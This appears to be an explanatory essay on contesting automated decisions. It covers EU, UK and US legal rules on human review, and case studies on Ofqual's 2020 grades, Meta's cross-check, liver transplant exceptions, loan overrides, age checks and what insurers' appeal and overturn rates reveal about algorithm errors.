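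The structure of the article supports this. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must also let people contest the decision. If letting people contest it were enough by itself, an organisation could automate any decision by adding an appeal form, and the exceptions would have little purpose.

In *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve draws a more relaxed lesson and advises keeping a human available to step back in when people feel that automation has treated them unfairly. This describes the contract exception well, but would not be enough for a company with no exception to rely on.

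The main question is therefore whether an exception applies. Kaamel notes that the AP's announcement doesn't say whether Uber invoked one. A ride-hailing company could reasonably argue that it must block an account within seconds if someone appears to be stealing from passengers. That argument is much weaker for low ratings, which build up over many trips, so a person has plenty of time to look at the file.

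A company could also delay the closure until the driver has had a chance to object. This would spare Joyce the loss of earnings, but a human would see only the cases of drivers who replied. In the earlier example, 40 of 179 drivers appealed. If the other 139 closures took effect automatically at the end of the week, they would still be solely automated decisions. To avoid that, an employee would have to review every case before the closure took effect.

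The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the text would let a company rely on software alone even where a human could have made the decision. This would make the contract exception easier to use, and more people would get human review only after the decision.

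### What other laws grant

The United Kingdom has already moved in that direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets a company justify most significant automated decisions by its "legitimate interests", meaning its own purposes weighed against the interests of the people affected. Mills & Reeve explain that the company must still tell people about the decisions and give them a way to contest the outcome, including human review. They add that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain.

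The EU's Digital Services Act also relies on review after the decision. Under Article 20, online platforms above a certain size must offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after they remove content or suspend an account. Software may make the first decision, but the platform cannot decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

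The EU's AI Act does less for individuals than its language about human oversight might suggest. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. This should help a reviewer, but it gives Joyce no way to reach one. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the decision. That answers part of Metikoš's complaint, but it applies only to high-risk systems and doesn't entitle her to a review.

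An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before then.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, should give drivers in the EU stronger protection. Kaamel explains that Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Article 11 adds a right to written reasons and a right to request a review, and the company must normally answer that request within two weeks. Joyce would therefore be entitled to a human decision before the closure and could request a review afterwards.

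American rules vary more. From January 2027, California's regulations on automated decisions require businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider the information that the person appealing submits. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but the legislature later postponed and amended the act.

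In 2024, the Biden administration told federal agencies to let people opt out of certain AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human where practicable. The Trump administration's replacement policy, issued in April 2025, dropped the opt-out but kept timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

| Rule | What the affected person gets | Does meaningful human involvement in the first decision remove the protection? |
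|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, no exception | A human decision from the start | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent | Review afterwards | Yes |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Review afterwards | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Review afterwards, inside and outside the platform | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation only | No |
| Platform Work Directive | A human decision from the start, then review | No |
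| California's privacy regulations | Exit beforehand, or review afterwards in its place | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text | Review afterwards | No, if the AI was still a substantial factor |
| US federal guidance, 2025 | Review afterwards, when appropriate | No, if the AI was still a principal basis |

### How a nominal human takes a decision outside the rule

Suppose Joyce's company hires an employee to click "confirm" whenever a score reaches 80. The same accounts close for the same reasons as before. But if a court accepts the click as meaningful involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Joyce loses the protection of the prohibition and the right to contest the decision under Article 22. If the court also follows the Amsterdam ruling, she loses the right to an explanation under the GDPR.

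To prevent this, regulators try to define what the person must do. The European guidelines that Metikoš cites require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. PPC Land reports that the AP went further in a March 2025 draft, which also required reviewers to use that authority when a case calls for it. California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

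An organisation can easily write authority into a reviewer's job description, but it is harder to tell from outside whether the reviewer uses it. A high rate of agreement with the software proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer would also agree nearly every time if the software were nearly always right. But in the ride-hailing example, 99 of the 179 accounts that scored 80 or more belonged to honest drivers, so an employee who confirmed 178 of the 179 closures could hardly have been checking the trip records.

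Courts rarely know the true error rate, so they need other evidence of how the reviews work. Useful records would show which documents the employee opened, how long they spent, whether they contacted the driver and how often they overturned the software's decision. Kaamel recommends keeping the software's output, the human judgment and the final outcome for each case, so that a regulator can reconstruct what happened. The Amsterdam judges had a description of Uber's procedure but very little of this kind of evidence. Even good records would show only that an employee did the work, because a conscientious reviewer can still miss the software's mistakes.

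Some laws avoid the problem by basing their test on how much the algorithm influenced the decision. Colorado's original test was whether AI was a "substantial factor", and the federal test is whether its output is a principal basis for the decision. Under either test, the employee who clicks "confirm" would not help the company much, because the score would still largely determine the result. But these rules provide only for review after the decision, while the GDPR's stronger protection is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

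The Platform Work Directive combines the stronger protection with a rule that covers every account closure. The rule still applies when a company adds a human to the process, though the company might claim to comply by having someone nominally make the decision. The directive requires the people who oversee automated systems to have the competence and authority to override them, but national courts may still have to decide whether two employees in Kraków who never speak to the driver have taken the decision or merely signed it. A similar question could arise under California's 2026 law on AI-only firing if a manager signs each dismissal without reading the file.

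## When does a bypass channel show that the algorithm is known to be unreliable?

Many laws now require bypass channels, so the existence of one is little evidence of how reliable the algorithm is. Joyce's company might offer appeals because every scoring system makes some mistakes and nobody can tell beforehand which account closures will be wrong. Or the company might already know roughly whom it will wrong. Its engineers might have tested the software, found that it closes the accounts of drivers who carry dialysis patients, and decided that an appeal form would cost less than a fix.

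These two readings are hard to separate, because any organisation that tests its system has measured some errors. Here, an organisation counts as knowing its algorithm is unreliable if it has measured errors that are worse than its own standards allow, or that fall heavily on people it could identify in advance.

### Five signs, and their innocent explanations

Outsiders rarely see internal test results, so they have to infer whether an organisation knows its algorithm is failing from what it does. A bypass channel is evidence of a known failure only if it is more common among organisations that know of one than among the rest. Suppose that one organisation in five is patching a failure it has measured. If 90% of those organisations offer appeals, and 80% of the others do too, finding an appeal form raises the probability of a known failure from 20% to 22%. Suppose also that 30% of the organisations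 patching a failure open a special route for one kind of customer, compared with 3% of the others. Finding that route raises the probability from 20% to 71%. These figures are invented, but they show why the details of a channel can be stronger evidence than its existence.

| Sign | Why it suggests a known failure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The channel opens soon after internal tests find errors | The test results probably prompted it | Careful organisations test a system and plan its appeals at the same time |
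| It serves a group that the model misjudges | The organisation can say where the model fails | No model fits everyone, and some facts are too rare to build in |
| Most people who use it succeed | Errors may be common | People with weak cases don't bother |
| The model stays the same while reviewers keep correcting the same error | The channel is replacing a repair | A repair may be impossible, or may cause worse errors elsewhere |
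| Protection goes first to people who can embarrass the organisation | The organisation expects errors and fears publicity | A mistake about a prominent person may affect a larger audience |

### England's 2020 A-level grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers in England estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be generous, so it used an algorithm to set the final grades.

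Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), an exam board's one-page explanation, describes how the algorithm worked. It started with the grades that each school's students had achieved from 2017 to 2019, adjusted them for differences in earlier attainment between those students and the class of 2020, and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If the prediction for a class of 30 contained three A*s, the top three students got them, and the fourth got an A at best, however good her work was. A brilliant student at a school that rarely produced top grades was therefore likely to get a lower grade than her work deserved.

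Ofqual knew that this method did not work for small classes, which had too few past results, so it made an exception. Classes of about five or fewer received their teachers' grades, and classes of up to about 15 received a blend of their teachers' grades and the algorithm's. The exception was a sensible response to a statistical limit, but it favoured private schools, which tend to teach smaller classes.

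Ofqual had also measured how accurate the algorithm was elsewhere. Its interim report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), published on results day, describes a test of the algorithm on 2019, when students sat real exams. At A-level it reproduced the exact grade in roughly six cases out of ten, and most of its errors were by one grade. The test was easier than the real task, because Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019 and ranked students by their actual exam marks instead.

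Exams are imprecise too, since two examiners can give the same essay different grades, so perfection is not a fair standard for the algorithm. But a student could lose a university place by missing one grade.

On 11 August 2020, Scotland abandoned the downgrades its own system had produced. That evening, two days before the English results, the education secretary announced that students could appeal using their results in mock exams, which schools set as practice. On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' estimates. Ofqual published the criteria for mock-exam appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August it dropped the downgrades, and students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

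The offer of appeals came after the accuracy tests, but its timing fits a response to the Scottish reversal much better than a response to the tests. Ofqual's own report is the best evidence that it knew about the errors. Mock results would at least have given reviewers facts that the algorithm lacked, but schools had held mocks at different times and under different conditions, and some had held none.

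The 39% is not an error rate, because many teachers had been generous. Ofqual had also checked whether the algorithm treated social groups differently. Its *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports similar adjustments overall, with larger changes for better-off students at grades A and A* and for worse-off students at lower grades. Comparing groups could not reveal the students most at risk, who were outliers within their own schools.

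Teachers' grades also had weaknesses. In Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, students' earlier attainment predicted their grades slightly better than in previous years. Teachers may have filtered out the luck of exam day, or they may have relied too heavily on past results. Ofqual had an estimate of the algorithm's error rate, but not of the error rate of the teachers' grades that replaced it.

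### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, kept lists of celebrities, politicians and other prominent users. If an ordinary user's post appeared to break the rules, Meta normally removed it and the user could appeal afterwards. A listed user's post stayed up while staff reviewed it again. Listed users therefore got suspensive effect without asking, because of who they were.

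Meta's cross-check programme became widely known in 2021 through documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, the documents showed that the programme included millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down. Meta says in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it built the programme to prevent over-enforcement, meaning action against posts that don't break its rules.

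Meta told its Oversight Board that it attempted about 100 million enforcement actions a day. Even if 99% of them were right, it would make a million mistakes daily. A mistake that silences a head of state during an election matters more than most.

In December 2022, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to rule on its moderation decisions, found that Meta had structured cross-check mainly around business concerns, although it had presented the programme as a way to meet its human rights commitments. Reviews of listed users' posts took more than five days on average, by which time most people who were going to see a harmful post had seen it. Meta also hadn't tracked whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions than its ordinary process.

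Meta replied that its changes would make the system "more effective, accountable and equitable". In 2023 it accepted 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but it refused to label the protected accounts publicly. Meta has kept the lists, and in April 2024 it renamed that part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. Another part works more like a referral: an algorithm ranks posts from all users and sends some for extra review.

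Cross-check shows that Meta did not trust its ordinary moderation with its most prominent users. It doesn't show that moderation was worse for them than for anyone else, and without accuracy figures Meta could not have known whether it was. If Meta had aimed to prevent the most harmful mistakes, it would have had good reason to include journalists and activists from the start, and much less reason to include business partners. Its choice of whom to include is therefore stronger evidence about its motives than about its error rate.

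### Exception points for liver transplants

Liver allocation in the United States is a case where everyone agrees that the score misjudges some people. Since 2002 the system has ranked patients by MELD (model for end-stage liver disease), which estimates from blood tests how likely a patient is to die within about three months. The patients with the highest scores generally get the first offers. The original formula was

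MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43,

where ln is the natural logarithm, bilirubin and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) reflect the state of the liver, and creatinine reflects the state of the kidneys. A small liver tumour may barely change any of these. A patient with cancer can therefore keep a low score until the tumour has grown too far for a transplant to help.

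The patient's hospital can request an exception, which replaces the calculated score with a higher one. *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), from the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre (UPMC), describes the current process. Requests for nine diagnoses, including liver cancer and cystic fibrosis, are approved automatically if the patient meets set clinical criteria. A national review board decides the other requests, and a request succeeds by default if the reviewers don't respond within 21 days. The board replaced 11 regional boards in May 2019, according to OPTN (2022), the network that runs organ allocation.

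Deciding how many points to add is harder. Under the old system, many exceptions started at 22 points and rose automatically every three months to reflect an assumed 10% increase in the risk of death (OPTN, 2017). A patient with a stable tumour therefore kept moving ahead of people who were getting sicker. OPTN now ties exception scores to the median score of recent transplant recipients. Since June 2022, it has calculated that median for the area around the donor's hospital so that patients at neighbouring transplant centres no longer get different scores for the same condition (Schumacher, 2025, *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*).

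There is good evidence that the old exceptions gave cancer patients too much priority. *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compares 266 patients before and after the network set the cancer exception at three points below the median.

| Outcome within a year | Cancer, before | No cancer, before | Cancer, after | No cancer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
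| Received a transplant | 80.9% | 56.3% | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Dropped off the waiting list | 8.5% | 27.1% | 11.4% | 12.5% |

The gap almost closed because patients without cancer did better. The rule change may not account for all of the improvement, because there were so few patients and the number of transplants was rising nationally.

National data suggest the same. In *Waitlist Outcomes for Exception and Non-exception Liver Transplant Candidates*, Ishaque, Beckett and colleagues followed 23,686 patients who joined the waitlist between February 2020 and February 2022. After adjusting for other differences, they found that cancer patients received transplants at a 27% lower rate than patients without exceptions, but had about the same risk of dying or dropping off the list. Some other exceptions gave too few extra points. Patients with bile duct cancer had twice the risk of patients without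 exceptions, and those with lung complications of cirrhosis had a 70% higher risk.

The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Kwong, Lake and colleagues, shows that the difference in transplant rates between patients with and without exceptions had narrowed considerably by 2024. Patients with exceptions made up 18.3% of the waiting list and 19.7% of recipients, down from about a third of recipients in 2010. Death rates on the list were still lower for patients with cancer exceptions and higher for those with other exceptions, though these figures don't adjust for differences between the groups.

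Exceptions that fall outside the standard criteria look worse. *Association of Non-Standardized MELD Score Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality* (Ahn, Kwong and colleagues, 2024) examined 60,322 patients, 17% of whom had received such an exception at least once. On average it raised their score from 11.9 to 23.9. Each extra point was associated with a 2% lower risk of death before transplant, which compounds to about 22% over 12 points. If these patients had been sicker than their blood tests suggested, they should have died more often than other patients with the same blood tests.

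When two patients were compared, the one who died sooner had the higher blood-test score 88.9% of the time. Including doctors' exceptions made the ranking less accurate, lowering that figure to 85.7%. Death before transplant is an incomplete measure of need, since a patient can also become too ill to transplant, but the result makes it unlikely that doctors were mainly helping patients whom the score had missed. After the national board took over, the proportion of patients with exceptions fell from 21.5% to 12.8%.

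Approval rates would have given little warning of this. UPMC reports that the board approved 84% of 4,179 cancer requests that had not qualified for automatic approval. The requests it refused involved more aggressive cancers on average, which suggests that reviewers were screening out patients whose disease was too advanced for a donated liver. A high approval rate can mean that the score is often wrong, that hospitals choose their requests well or that reviewers are lenient. Telling these explanations apart requires following what happens to the patients.

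### What banks learn from overrides

Banks have long been able to use loan officers' overrides to check a lending model. When an officer approves someone the model would refuse, or refuses someone it would approve, the bank can record the override and, if it made the loan, later check how the loan performed. A successful appeal provides the same kind of evidence about the model.

American regulators made this standard practice in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another banking regulator, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. According to the version reproduced by the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures bank deposits, an override indicates that the model "is not performing as intended or has limitations". A high override rate, or an override process that consistently improves the results, is often a sign that the model needs revision.

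The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) lists "excessive overrides" among examples of banks using their models inconsistently. On that view, the fault may lie with loan officers who make exceptions for people they like, rather than with the model.

Loan outcomes can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose officers approve 200 people whom the model refused, and the model predicts that 24 of them will default. If only 10 do, the officers know something the model lacks, and the bank should find out what it is. If 30 do, the bank should leave the model alone and stop the overrides. The test can't be used when officers refuse people the model would have approved, because nobody finds out whether those people would have repaid.

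Joyce's company could use the same method. Its reviewers reopened 26 of 179 closed accounts, an override rate of about 15%. Once their notes show several closures involving clinic trips, the company can no longer call the next one an unforeseeable mistake.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not mention overrides. Under the new guidance, banks should still compare a model's output with actual outcomes. If a model no longer performs as expected, the listed options are "overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment". An overlay is a correction applied on top of the model's output, so a bank may reasonably correct the output instead of fixing the model. SR 11-7 contained a stronger caution about a related practice: conservative adjustments could hold back model development if a bank treated them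 as a reason not to improve the model.

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, excludes generative AI, and sets no enforceable standards. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin on the same day, so both documents that told banks to monitor overrides are no longer in effect. Many banks will probably keep monitoring them because the information is valuable. In Britain, guidance from the data protection regulator, ICO's *Human review*, still tells organisations to log every override and the reason for it.

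### Age checks with an identity document as fallback

Websites and apps increasingly use software to estimate whether a user is old enough, from a selfie or from how the person uses the account. If the software mistakes an adult for a child, the adult can usually prove their age another way, often with an identity document.

Companies and regulators are fairly open about the errors. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six systems that estimate age from faces in 2024, no system was best for everyone, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, accepts that facial age estimation can be highly effective. But in its 2025 guidance, it suggests requiring an estimated age well above the legal minimum, much as shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification.

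Suppose age estimates are right on average but spread around the true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the pass mark is 18, about 37% of 17-year-olds get through. Raising the pass mark to 25 cuts that to 0.4%, but 84% of 22-year-olds then fail and have to show a document. Nearly all of them will pass that check, because they are adults.

In this design, most people who use the fallback succeed, and it serves exactly the people the model can't classify. These are two of the five signs, but the provider has hidden nothing. It chose the pass mark based on the known size of the error. Young adults will routinely be referred to the fallback, and the main question is how much it burdens them.

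Appealing an age decision can put a person's identity documents at risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor that handled its age appeals. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, addresses part of this problem by forbidding platforms to make government identification the only way to prove age.

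Other providers estimate age from behaviour. YouTube began doing this in the United States in August 2025, and it lets adults correct a wrong result with an identity document, a credit card or a selfie. Before introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that predicting age would sometimes be difficult even for advanced systems. ChatGPT treats users as under 18 when the prediction is uncertain, and adults can restore full access by sending a selfie to an outside verification company. A selfie check may also use an algorithm to estimate age, so a young-looking adult could fail both checks.

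### Candour, and channels that never existed

If outsiders treated every bypass channel as an admission that the algorithm is unreliable, organisations would have a reason to close their channels. The transplant network publishes its exception criteria and monitors the results, which allowed researchers to show that some exceptions were too generous. Researchers would have no such evidence about a company that hides its error rates and offers no appeals. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready in case reviewers start to doubt a system's competence, and that advice also applies to organisations whose systems work.

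Leaving a model unchanged can be defensible too. Designers could add tumour size to the MELD formula, but some of the other qualifying diseases are so rare that they may have too few patients to estimate a reliable weight. For these diseases, a written exception is the more careful choice, provided somebody checks the outcomes and corrects the number of points when it is wrong. Ofqual's exception for small classes had a similar justification, but the students received their grades only once, so nobody could improve the exception the following year.

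A bypass channel that is older than the algorithm is not evidence that the algorithm is known to be unreliable. For example, the appeal rights for Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, two automated welfare systems that wrongly accused many people, came from laws that predated the systems.

The lack of a bypass channel doesn't show that an algorithm is reliable either. MELD underestimated how ill many women were, partly because women tend to have less muscle and therefore less creatinine in their blood for the same kidney damage. No standard exception gave them extra points for this. Instead, the network added sex to the formula in July 2023. In 2024 men and women received transplants at nearly the same rate, 111.8 and 108.8 per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to Kwong and colleagues. Women on the list still died at a higher rate before a transplant, 15.0 per 100 patient-years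 compared with 12.4 for men.

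## What do appeal and overturn rates say about the algorithm?

In 2024, American health insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The requests were made under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the country's public health insurance for older people. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF.

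It is tempting to conclude that insurers get four refusals in five wrong. But the 80.7% describes only the refusals that somebody appealed.

### Between 9% and 98%

Insurers reversed about 9.3% of all refusals on appeal (11.5% × 80.7%) and upheld another 2.2%. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%.

If every appeal was decided correctly, the appeal figures are compatible with anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8% of all refusals being wrongful. The share is 9.3% if every unappealed refusal was right and 97.8% if every one was wrong.

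Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the 3.6 million refusals that no reviewer looked at again. Shavell argues that wronged people are more likely to appeal, so these refusals were probably wrongful less often than the appealed ones. About 45% of all refusals were wrongful if the unreviewed ones were wrongful half as often as the appealed ones, and 16% if they were wrongful a tenth as often. The appeal records contain no evidence for choosing between these two assumptions.

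The overturn rate also depends on the denominator. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests and approved more than 90% of them. They later reversed roughly 380,000 decisions, which is four in five of those appealed but only 0.7% of all decisions. An insurer could correctly cite the lower rate and a critic the higher one.

These figures don't measure how well algorithms perform either, because insurers use software, including AI, to review some requests while staff decide others, and the published totals don't separate the two. KFF also warns that an insurer may reverse a denial only because the doctor supplied a document on appeal that was missing from the original request.

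Such a refusal can still be a wrongful decision in the sense used here, because the patient did in fact qualify for the treatment. But, as with Joyce's repair receipt, the missing document isn't evidence that the insurer or its software misread the file. Reversals based on new evidence are better evidence of missing information than of how well the system used the information it had.

### Why the figures for 2025 are lower

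KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal Marketplace, where people buy individual policies.

The Medicare Advantage overturn rates of 80.7% for 2024 and 67% for 2025 measure different things, so the fall doesn't show that insurers became stricter. For 2024, KFF added up the appeals and reversals that all Medicare Advantage insurers reported to the government. For 2025, it collected percentages from the websites of the six largest insurers. Those percentages cover standard but not urgent requests, and are supposed to include every level of appeal, whereas the 2024 figures cover appeals to the insurer itself.

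KFF had the percentages but not the number of appeals, so it weighted each insurer by how many people it covers. This can change the result considerably. Suppose two insurers cover the same number of people. One decides 9,000 appeals and overturns its original decision in 90% of them, while the other decides 1,000 and overturns 40%. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of 85%, but weighting the insurers equally gives 65%.

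Real insurers differ about as much. In 2025, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed refusals and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. In 2024, members appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's refusals, compared with 19.9% at CVS, so Kaiser's low overturn rate had little effect on that year's total.

The gap between the three markets may also reflect differences in outside review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen automatically in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more carefully at appeals, which would raise their overturn rate even if their original decisions were no worse.

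### Care after a hospital stay

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises further figures from the inspector general on three kinds of care that patients may need after leaving hospital. The last two columns below are calculated as before, assuming that every appeal reached the right result.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible wrongful share | Highest possible wrongful share |
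|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

Between 36% and 95% of appeals succeeded, but the minimum share of refusals that were wrongful is similar across the groups. Patients refused a nursing facility appealed half as often as those refused a long-term care hospital, which offsets much of the difference in success rates.

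The 95% success rate could mean that insurers are refusing nursing care that patients plainly need. KFF suggests another possible explanation, that insurers expect few appeals and would rather give in than let a case reach the independent reviewer. Losing there harms a plan's star rating, the government's public score for its quality. An insurer with this motive might reverse some refusals that it still considered correct. Either way, the original refusals delayed the requested care by five to six days on average.

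### Reversals as a lower bound

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) argues that successful appeals are a poor way to estimate how many mistakes a system makes but a good way to set a minimum for that number. The three authors work at Meta and write about posts that software removes from online platforms, but their reasoning applies to other decisions.

An overturn rate is a reliable estimate of the algorithm's error rate only if the people who appeal resemble those who don't. The number of overturned decisions still gives a minimum number of errors. If a platform concedes that 47,000 removals were mistakes, it made at least that many, whether the appeals came from typical users or a few persistent ones.

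Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number reversed on appeal and *F* the unknown number of wrongful removals. Since every reversal identifies a wrongful removal, *R* ≤ *F*. Now suppose the platform has declared an error budget *b*, the largest share of removals that it will allow to be wrong. If

*R*/*D* > *b*,

it has exceeded its budget, and nobody has to sample any decisions to establish this. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has a budget of 3%. At least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, so it missed its target.

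The platform might reply that it granted some of those appeals by mistake or out of goodwill. Let *ε* be the share of reversals that don't reflect a real error. The platform has still missed its target if (1 − *ε*)*R*/*D* > *b*. With 47,000 reversals and room for 30,000 errors, the finding holds unless *ε* is at least

1 − 30,000/47,000 = 36.2%.

The platform would have met its target only if more than a third of the appeals it granted were undeserved. The paper recommends publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether that many undeserved reversals are plausible.

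The minimum also holds while appeals are still arriving. A platform that will eventually have 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 when about 64% of them are in. A worse system that will eventually have 150,000 passes 30,000 sooner, when 20% are in.

The argument depends on several conditions. Health insurance provides examples of how each can fail.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Each reversal belongs to the group of decisions being counted | The 2024 total includes reversals of refusals from 2023 |
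| Each decision counts only once | Two levels of appeal record the same reversal |
| The reviewer has the same evidence and applies the same standard | The doctor sends in a scan that was missing |
| A reversal means that the original decision was wrong | The insurer gives in to avoid outside review |
| The target was set in advance for this group of decisions | The insurer has only a long-term goal, or no target |

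The third condition is the hardest for the channels described so far to meet, because one of the main purposes of an appeal is to let people add facts. Agarwal and colleagues treat a case with new evidence as a new decision, and count such reversals towards *ε*. The minimum is therefore most useful where the evidence rarely changes, as with a post that reviewers can reread. It is weaker for medical care, where new records may be added to the file between the refusal and the appeal.

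Suppose Medicare Advantage insurers had promised to misjudge the evidence in front of them in no more than 5% of refusals. In fact, 9.3% of refusals were reversed, so the insurers would have broken that promise unless at least 46% of the reversals were due to new documents or something else other than misjudgment. The public data don't give the reasons for reversals, so nobody outside the insurers can say whether 46% is realistic.

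### What a clean result leaves open

A platform can stay within its budget on this test and still make bad decisions. Few people may have appealed, or reviewers may have refused appeals they should have granted. A platform could also pass by granting fewer appeals, which would leave wrongful removals in place.

Sometimes the software can't fail the test. If people can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed a budget of 3%, however bad the software is. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative" and to set the rule for doing so before they look at the data.

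The paper shows that a platform would hardly ever detect bad decisions by checking whether reversals exceed the upper limit that a random audit gives for wrongful removals. Suppose wrongful removals rise from 50,000 to 150,000. A sound audit will nearly always put its upper limit above 150,000, and reversals can't exceed 150,000 if each one corrects a real error. Reversals will therefore almost never exceed the limit unless the audit or the appeal records are faulty. An audit is still the only way to learn about the unappealed decisions, but the platform has to compare its results with a fixed target.

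Outsiders can run the basic test only if the platform defines the group of decisions and publishes how many decisions were in it, how many people could appeal, and how many of the decisions were reversed. The platform must also publish an error budget that it set beforehand and independently of the appeals.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy and explain how they calculated them, but it doesn't define accuracy or require platforms to commit to a target. A platform may define accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned, in which case refusing more appeals makes the software look more accurate.

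The paper contains no data, so it doesn't show how often real platforms exceed their budgets. It comes from employees of a company whose own moderation could look bad under this test, which makes it harder to dismiss as a critic's invention. But it gives no example of a platform publishing a target in advance, which is the most important step.

### The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time

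A well-known accusation against a medical algorithm depends on an overturn rate. The algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, since 2020. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*.

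According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment and punished employees who departed from them. They also say the company knew the program had a "90% error rate".

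That figure comes from a later paragraph, where the plaintiffs claim "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of UnitedHealth's denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative judges. The legal phrase means that they believe the claim but don't know it first-hand. Even if it is true, 90% is an overturn rate.

The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The two figures imply that UnitedHealth reversed 0.18% of its denials, so the wrongful share could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The plaintiffs cite the 0.2% as evidence that the company relies on patients not appealing, but the success rate of appeals shows less about the other denials when fewer people appeal. The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of a different market, individual policies sold under the Affordable Care Act. The inspector general's figures for nursing facilities are closer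 to the dispute and give a minimum wrongful share of 17%, but they cover many insurers and don't show which denials involved nH Predict.

A wrongful denial also doesn't necessarily mean that nH Predict made an error. The program forecasts days of care, while the insurer decides whether care is still medically necessary. A forecast of 14 days might be a good average for similar patients and still be far too short for one of them. If employees had to follow the forecast, as the plaintiffs allege, the resulting denial is partly attributable to the program. But if a doctor denied care without considering the forecast, the reversal provides no evidence about the program.

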